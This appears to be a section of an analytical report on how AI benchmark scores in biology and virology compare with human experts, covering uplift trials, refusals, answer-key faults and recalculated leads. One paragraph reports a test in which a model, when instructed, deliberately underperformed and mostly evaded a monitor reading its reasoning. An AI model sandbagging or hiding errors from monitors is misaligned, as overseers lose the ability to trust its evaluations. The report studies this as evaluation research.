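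The paper reports that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. That is well above the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, and above the top of their interval. But the two ranges overlap slightly, because the low end of the written-test interval corresponds to a rise from 5% to about 12%, or 2.4 times.

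Novices with models also beat the expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test:

| Who answered | Score on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|
| Models alone | 49.2% |
| Experts without models | 32.5% |
| Novices with models | 25.3% |

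The models scored about 17 points higher than the experts, but novices using the models scored 7 points lower than the experts and just over half as high as the models did alone. The test involved no laboratory work, so manual skill can't explain the difference. A model that outscores experts in molecular biology therefore doesn't necessarily enable people with access to it to do the same.

Models alone also outscored novices using models on most of the other benchmarks. On LAB-Bench, for instance, the models scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which the novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. Contamination may have contributed to the novices' lead, because a few participants had found questions from that test online. The researchers stopped collecting data on it early for that reason.

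Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. That makes sense when the model is usually right and the novice usually isn't. In the laboratory, the same habit would lead a beginner to spend days on an experiment that could never work, as seems to have happened in the cloning task. An experienced scientist would be more likely to notice the mistake first.

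### The UK AI Security Institute's protocols and troubleshooting

The UK AI Security Institute also reports a large benefit for written protocols. Non-experts who used leading models to write a protocol for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that used only the internet. The interval around this estimate runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

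The practical size of the effect depends on what share of the internet group succeeded, which the Institute doesn't report. If 10% of that group wrote a feasible protocol, odds 4.7 times as high would mean 34% with models, more than three times the share. If half of them did, the figure with models would be 82%, well under twice the share. The Institute also doesn't report how many people took part.

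"Feasible" refers mainly to a score. The Institute uses a language model to mark AI-written protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. The Institute then had "select protocols" tried in a real laboratory to validate the marking, and it reports that models' protocols have proved feasible there.

Testing protocols in the laboratory is better than only marking them, and few evaluators do it. But the Institute doesn't disclose how many protocols it tested, how it chose them or how many failed. If it tested only high-scoring protocols, their success would show that protocols with high scores can work, but not that those with low scores fail. To measure criterion validity, evaluators would need to test a random sample from across the scale and check whether protocols that score eight work more often than those that score four.

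The troubleshooting result, "up to 90% better" than experts (just under 84% against 44%), comes from written questions that simulate common laboratory problems. Language models mark the answers, and the Institute doesn't give the size of the expert panel. Its summary of milestones calls the skill "lab-based troubleshooting", which could mislead because neither the experts nor the models were working on a real experiment.

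In the Institute's internal laboratory studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The Institute gives no success rates and doesn't say how a group without models did. The Active Site trial, by contrast, found no clear link between heavier use and success. Even a strong link wouldn't show that the models caused the success, since a determined person would probably use the model more and repeat failed steps more often.

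The four main results for novices use different measures, so it helps to see them together.

| Study | What novices had to do | With models | Internet alone | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Complete three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (success rates) |
| Hong and colleagues | Grow cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (success rates) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer questions and solve computer-based tasks | Over 17% | About 5% | 4.16 (odds) |
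| UK AI Security Institute | Write a feasible protocol | Not given | Not given | 4.7 (odds) |

The two large ratios come from work on paper or on a screen, and the two small ones come from laboratory work. The people and tasks also differed, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference in ratios is due to the laboratory itself.

### Experienced scientists at the bench

These studies measure how much a model helps a beginner, and none of them compares a model with an expert in the laboratory. A model could outperform every expert at diagnosing failed experiments and still be of little help to someone who can't describe the failure or carry out the fix. The Active Site result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that models troubleshoot better than experts, but much better evidence against the idea that a model with expert-level scores quickly turns beginners into competent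 laboratory workers.

The trial also tested models that newer ones have long since overtaken. Four leading models came out during the trial, according to a commentary by one of its authors that METR (2026) published. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. They expect that future trials could find a larger benefit. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have repeated the trial with the 2026 models.

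Newer models still have trouble turning knowledge into a complete plan. GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of attempts on the cloning benchmark, and it failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 protocol tasks. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that a lack of basic knowledge rarely causes these failures, and that experts still need to review protocols written by models.

There also appears to be no trial published in 2026 or earlier that randomly gave experienced scientists access to a model at the bench and counted how many experiments worked. The result of such a trial is hard to predict. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask precise questions and recognise bad advice, so they may get more out of a model than novices do. But experts also have less to learn from it. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google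 DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory. This finding is relevant to experienced scientists, but a report on how people use AI can't show how their experiments would have gone without it.

Laboratories can also test a model's suggestions directly, without a novice in between. OpenAI evaluated how well a model could improve a routine reaction for joining pieces of DNA. The reaction takes place in a single tube at one temperature and has a clear measure of success, so the outcome depends less on the skill of the person pipetting. To compare the model with experts, a laboratory could ask specialists to suggest improvements to the same reaction, then test both sets of suggestions without knowing who proposed which.

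A similar design would work for troubleshooting. Researchers could collect real failed experiments and randomly assign each one to either a model or an expert, with the same photographs and notes. Technicians would then follow the advice without knowing its source. If experts' advice fixed 40% of the failures and the model's fixed 60%, about 95 experiments in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model's advice fixed only 46%, the same chance of detection would require more than a thousand experiments in each group.

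Running such a trial would be difficult but not impossibly expensive. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and says that skilled staff are harder to find than money. It expects trials with experts to be harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define when the research is new. Defining success is much less of a problem in troubleshooting, since a laboratory can usually tell whether a failed experiment now works.

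Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is relatively cheap. Researchers could therefore test the benchmarks themselves by including several models with very different VCT scores. If advice from the high scorers fixed more experiments than advice from the low scorers, VCT would have some criterion validity for models. Giving the experts in the trial the same test would show whether it also predicts which of them give the best advice.

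## Recalculating the gap for three current claims

Some faults make the model's lead look too large, others make it look too small, and researchers have measured only a few of them, so a list of faults doesn't show who is ahead. A reader can still work out a corrected gap, or at least a range, by taking the steps in order.

### The procedure

1. Write down the reported gap, the number of questions, the number of experts, and whether the expert figure is a mean, a median, a high percentile or a pooled score.
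2. List each fault, note whether it makes the model's lead too large or too small, and add its size if anyone has measured it.
3. Cross out any effect that appears on the list twice.
4. Apply the measured corrections, and keep those that rest on an assumption in separate rows.
5. Work out how large the remaining faults would have to be to erase the gap, and judge whether that is believable.

Step 1 takes more care than it seems to, because reports can label the same expert figure differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives 22.1% as the median virologist's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published seven months later, gives 22.1% as the mean. This difference probably matters little, but confusing a typical expert's score with a very good expert's can change the result.

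Step 3 matters most for answer options, because the guessing correction and asking the questions without options both remove lucky answers. In Chen's study, the best score fell from 91% to 77% without options, and lucky guesses account for three of those 14 points. Subtracting both corrections would remove those three points twice. Double counting can also happen when correcting the human scores. An expert who gives up on a question outside her specialty could be counted under effort, time and specialty, but her score can rise by only one question.

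For step 5, it helps to express the gap as a share of the questions the experts missed:

break-even share = (model's score − expert score) / (100% − expert score)

If a model scores 60% and experts score 40%, the break-even share is 20/60, or a third. Experts would match the model if better conditions let them correctly answer a third of the questions they had missed. Likewise, contamination would have to supply a third of the test's answers to explain the model's whole lead.

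Two earlier results give a rough idea of how much of their lost score experts can recover. On reflection, GPQA's validators attributed about a quarter of their disagreements with the answer key to their own mistakes. On OpenAI's multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the 80th-percentile expert scored 63% and the experts' pooled answers scored 80%, so pooling recovered 46% of what that expert had missed. A break-even share of 20% is therefore easy to believe. A second look probably wouldn't recover 45%, though a group might, and a share of 85% is very hard to believe.

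### Faults that make models look worse

Many of the faults described in the earlier sections favour the model. Leaving out the faults that disadvantage it would bias the recalculation towards the experts.

Refusals, which many tests mark as wrong answers, are the easiest of these to measure. On the tacit-knowledge questions, OpenAI found refusal rates ranging from 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 30% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It attributes an apparent dip in GPT-5.2 Thinking's score to those refusals.

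If a model scores *s* and refuses a share *r* of the questions, there are three ways to report the result:

- refusals count as wrong: s
- refusals are left out: s/(1 − r)
- refusals count as right: s + r

Marking refusals wrong gives the lowest score the model could have gotten if it had answered every question, and marking them right gives the highest. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, which may be too generous if those questions are harder. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on the tacit-knowledge questions with refusals marked wrong, about 86% with them left out, and 90.0% with them marked right. The experts' pooled score was 80%, so the model is behind them if refusals are marked wrong and ahead under the other two methods.

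Correcting for refusals makes sense if the claim is about what the model knows, but not if it is about how much help a student gets with a failed virology experiment, because a refusal gives her no help.

A model's settings can matter as much. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI measured Grok 4 Fast at 85% when it could reason before answering and 62% when it couldn't. The best settings aren't always obvious. Meta tested its model with various standing instructions and found that it did best on written biology and chemistry questions with none, according to the company's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

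Models can also lose marks for the form of an answer. Some models tested for the *Beam Model Technical Report* copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, so the marking software treated the answers as missing. Reflection, which makes Beam, removed the dollar signs before marking. Meta used a second model to extract badly formatted answers. The GPQA Diamond leaderboard may include an uncorrected case. Mistral Medium 3.5 scores 35% there, below the 44% of the older Mistral Small 3.1, possibly in part because the software accepts only a few fixed wordings.

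Access to tools can change whether models or experts score higher. LitQA is a LAB-Bench task whose questions usually depend on one particular paper. None of the four models that Meta tested on it beat the human experts without a search tool, but scores rose dramatically when the models had one. In a fair comparison, both sides have a search tool or neither does.

Strong models gained 7 to 10 points on the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, which suggests that wrong answer keys tend to lower their scores. The exam also kept only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose a model and an expert each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, with no link between the questions they get right. If the organisers then drop every question the model answered correctly, the model scores zero on the remaining 500 and the expert still scores 50%. The effect is largest for the models used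 to filter the questions and fades for later models, which make different mistakes. None of the four tests below is known to have used this kind of filter, so the tables have no row for its effect.

A model might also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Because OpenAI asked for this behaviour, the experiment shows only that the model can do it. Any effect of deliberate underperformance on the tests below cannot be quantified.

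### GPQA Diamond

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score on the Vals AI leaderboard on 1 September 2026, with 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had 95.20% and Grok 4.6 had 94.70%. OpenAI reports 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of model or tester changes the gap by only about a point.

The gap changes by 11 points depending on the expert figure. OpenAI's new panel scored 70%. The original validators scored 81%, but the questions were selected partly because those validators got them right.

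| How the lead is calculated | Lead over 70% | Lead over 81% | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as reported | 25 points | 14 points | Measured |
| Corrected for blind guessing | 34 points | 19 points | Calculated from the scores |
| Without options, if experts lose only their lucky guesses | 17 points | 2 points | Model measured on 79 questions, experts assumed |
| Without options, if experts lose 22 points, as people did on medical questions | 29 points | 18 points | Model measured on 79 questions, experts assumed |
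| All nine of the model's errors are faults in the key, and experts gain nothing | 30 points | 19 points | Assumed upper limit |

These rows are alternatives, so adding their effects would count some of them twice. For example, the two rows without answer options already remove lucky guesses.

The 70% is the better baseline, and the 81% is more useful as a stress test. If OpenAI's panel had only ten people, its margin of error would reach up to 81%, so the right-hand column also shows how much of the gap would remain if the panel had been weak by chance.

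The model's lead nearly disappears in only one row, where it is 2 points. This difference is well within the error of a 79-question sample, so on the harshest assumptions the model and the validators would be level. That row uses an expert score inflated by selection and a model score that predates the latest releases. The best model in Chen's study scored 91% with options. If the current leader also lost 14 points without them, it would score about 81%, and both rows without options would rise by four or five points.

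The break-even shares are 85% against the fresh panel and 76% against the validators. OpenAI's panel missed 59 questions on average and would have needed to get about 50 of them right to break even. No plausible change in time, pay or tools would have raised its score that much, though a panel from better-matched specialties might have started from a higher score.

Contamination could explain the lead only if the model had memorized the answers to between 151 and 168 of the 198 questions. Searches found leaked copies of only 1.9% to 4.2% of the questions. Nobody has measured how many answers the leading models memorized, but a model that had memorized 85% of them should score at least 85% when the answer options are removed. The best model in Chen's study scored 77% without them.

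Errors in the answer key can make little difference to the result, since the model disagrees with the key on only nine questions. But a model can lead a 70% baseline by at most 30 points, and this model's score is already nearly perfect, so GPQA Diamond can no longer show whether newer models are increasing their lead over experts.

The lead on the test as given is therefore solid, at about 25 points over the best available baseline. It is much less certain how much of that lead would remain with free-form answers, because nobody has measured how experts perform in that format.

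### Virology

GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on all 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% after OpenAI switched off its biology content filters for testing, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Both scores are at least ten points above the 43.8% that o3 scored in 2025.

OpenAI also says the expert panel had 36 virologists. This fits the shares of experts that SecureBio reported for earlier models, since 34, 29 and 27 out of 36 are 94%, 81% and 75%. The experts' mean score was 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as the 80th percentile. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 11 points and the mean has a margin of error of about ±4 points. Including the error from the choice of questions, the margin on the model's lead is about ±7 points.

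The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory work with viruses and other pathogens that infect people. Reflection ran 13 models with downloadable weights on the test's 100 questions, three times each, without tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores from 48.3% to 61%, with Beam's the highest. The expert reference is 31%, slightly above the median for biologists who answered questions in their own areas.

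| | Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-6 Astra | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 13 models | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 55.8% | 48.3% to 61% | Measured |
| Expert score | 22.1% | 31% | Measured |
| Reported lead | 34 points | 17 to 30 points | Measured |
| Lead with refusals left out | 38 points | Not reported | Assumes refused questions are no harder |
| Lead with refusals counted as right | 41 points | Not reported | Measured upper limit |
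| Lead if answer options favour the model by 17 points | 17 points | 0 to 13 points | Assumed from medical questions |
| Break-even share | 43% | 25% to 43% | Calculated |

To match GPT-6 Astra, the average virologist would have had to answer two and a half times as many questions correctly, including 43% of those they missed. On the pathogen test, experts would need to score about 1.6 times as high to match the weakest of the 13 models and about twice as high to match Beam.

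The biggest deduction in the table is the 17 points for answer options. That figure was measured on medical questions with models that are now several generations old, and nobody has measured the effect on either virology test. The experts' scores may also have been too low. In the illustrations from the section on test conditions, experts who overstated their specialties could have lowered the panel's average by 12 points, and experts who gave up on hard questions could have lowered it by five. Together, the three deductions total 34 points, which would exactly erase GPT-6 Astra's lead.

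That sum is too pessimistic about the model. An expert who had claimed a specialty he hadn't mastered would be more likely to give up on its questions, so the 12 and the five overlap. Neither fault can explain the scores at the top of the panel. The best fifth presumably includes the virologists who knew their areas well and kept trying, and GPT-6 Astra leads the 80th percentile by 25 points. Deducting 17 points for the options still leaves it about eight points ahead. SecureBio also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every individual expert on all four of its knowledge tests. Up to about 8% of such virologists could still be better than the model, because a random panel of 36 would miss all of them about one time in 20.

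Test-takers answer SecureBio's World-Class Biology test in their own words, without answer options. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, and the expert reference is 14%, so a model can have a large lead without seeing options. But the questions cover knowledge that, according to SecureBio, only a handful of specialists in the world have, so we can learn little from the low expert score about how biologists do in their own fields. The Virology Capabilities Test matches questions to specialties but shows the options. Therefore, neither the answer options nor a mismatch in specialty can explain both leads.

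Images don't seem to explain the lead either. On the 107 questions in the revised Virology Capabilities Test that need no image, GLM-5.2, the best of Reflection's 13 models, scored 56.4% and experts scored 21.1%. That 35-point lead is close to GPT-6 Astra's on the original test, though the questions and models differ.

The marking rule affects the apparent lead more, because both tests give credit on a select-all-that-apply question only if every statement is judged correctly. If a question has seven statements and errors on them are independent, getting 55.8% of questions right corresponds to judging 92% of statements correctly, and 22.1% corresponds to 81%. The lead is then 11 points per statement, compared with 34 points per question. It would be 18 points with four statements and eight with ten. The model is ahead in every case, but "two and a half times as good as a virologist" would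 be a poor description of the difference.

A group of virologists might still beat GPT-6 Astra, but it would take at least eight of them, compared with six to beat o3. This keeps the earlier assumption that no two virologists make the same mistake, under which seven who pooled their answers would score about 53% and eight about 60%.

The weakest model's lead on the pathogen test is much less secure. Its break-even share of 25% is about the share that GPQA's validators recovered on reflection, and the assumed deduction for answer options would erase the lead. Sampling error also matters more with only 100 questions. Meta puts the margin for a model with nearly the same score at about nine points either way, but it reports the expert figure as 31.0 ± 0.0, which wrongly implies that the panel's score has no sampling error. The strongest of the 13 models leads by 30 points, which leaves much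 more room for such errors.

### Open-ended ProtocolQA

Whether the model outperforms experts on the 108 free-form ProtocolQA questions depends on which expert score it is compared with. OpenAI's 19 scientists had a median score of 42%, and a second expert figure was 54%.

A score of 43.8% has circulated for GPT-5.3-Codex, which would place it just above the median expert's 42%. But OpenAI writes in that model's system card that every model tested scored below both 42% and 54%. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI compares the models only with the 54% figure, which none of them reached, so a reader can't tell whether any of them had passed the median.

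The September 2026 result for GPT-6 Astra is more precise. The model scored 41.4% with refusals marked wrong and 45.4% with them marked right, which implies it refused about 4% of the time.

| GPT-6 Astra's score | Against the median expert, 42% | Against the higher figure, 54% | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.4%, refusals wrong | 0.6 points behind | 12.6 points behind | Measured |
| 43.1%, refusals left out | 1.1 points ahead | 10.9 points behind | Assumes refused questions are no harder |
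| 45.4%, refusals right | 3.4 points ahead | 8.6 points behind | Measured upper limit |

None of the differences in the middle column is large enough to show whether the model or the typical scientist is better. With 108 questions, the model's score has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and the median of 19 people has a similar margin.

The right-hand column has a different problem, because OpenAI has given the 54% two meanings. In August 2025, and again in February and April 2026, it was the consensus score, from the experts' pooled answers. In September 2026 it became the score of the 80th-percentile expert. Both scores could happen to be 54%, but OpenAI doesn't explain the change. If 54% is the consensus score, GPT-6 Astra loses to the pooled answers of 19 scientists, which wouldn't reflect badly on it. If 54% is the 80th-percentile score, the model loses to about four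 of those scientists working alone, which would be a serious objection to any claim that it troubleshoots published protocols better than experts.

GPT-6 Astra would have needed about 14 more correct answers to reach 54%. Refusals could account for at most four of them. The other nine or ten would have to come from the 59 answers that were neither refusals nor marked correct, so the model would reach 54% if about one in six of those had been wrongly rejected.

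The answer key may be too strict. OpenAI made these questions by removing the options from multiple-choice ones, and a failed experiment can have more than one reasonable fix. Without the options to show which fix the question writer had in mind, a test-taker who proposes a different one that would also work may get no credit. The scientists faced the same problem, so a more generous key would raise their scores too. OpenAI could settle this by asking biologists to re-mark both sets of answers without knowing which came from the model.

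The slow progress on this test is another reason to check the answer key. In August 2025, o3 was the best model on it and scored below 42%. Thirteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, even though it beat o3 by 12 points on the Virology Capabilities Test. Models may remain weak at this kind of troubleshooting, or the key may exclude so many good answers that nobody can score much higher.

Results on TroubleshootingBench make a lasting weakness less likely. This benchmark is also free-form, and its protocols aren't available online. Every model scored below the 80th-percentile expert in 2025, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% against that expert's 36.4%, or 63.5% if refusals count as correct. The model leads a very good scientist on these private protocols but only matches a typical one on published protocols, where recall should have helped it most. Some of this difference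 may be chance, since one panel had 12 experts and the other had 19.

GPT-6 Astra's lead over experts at laboratory troubleshooting could thus be reported as 34 points, 12 points or minus one point, depending on the test. An average of the three would combine a lead over the mean virologist, a lead over the 80th-percentile scientist and a tie with the median scientist, so it wouldn't measure the model's lead over any one kind of expert.
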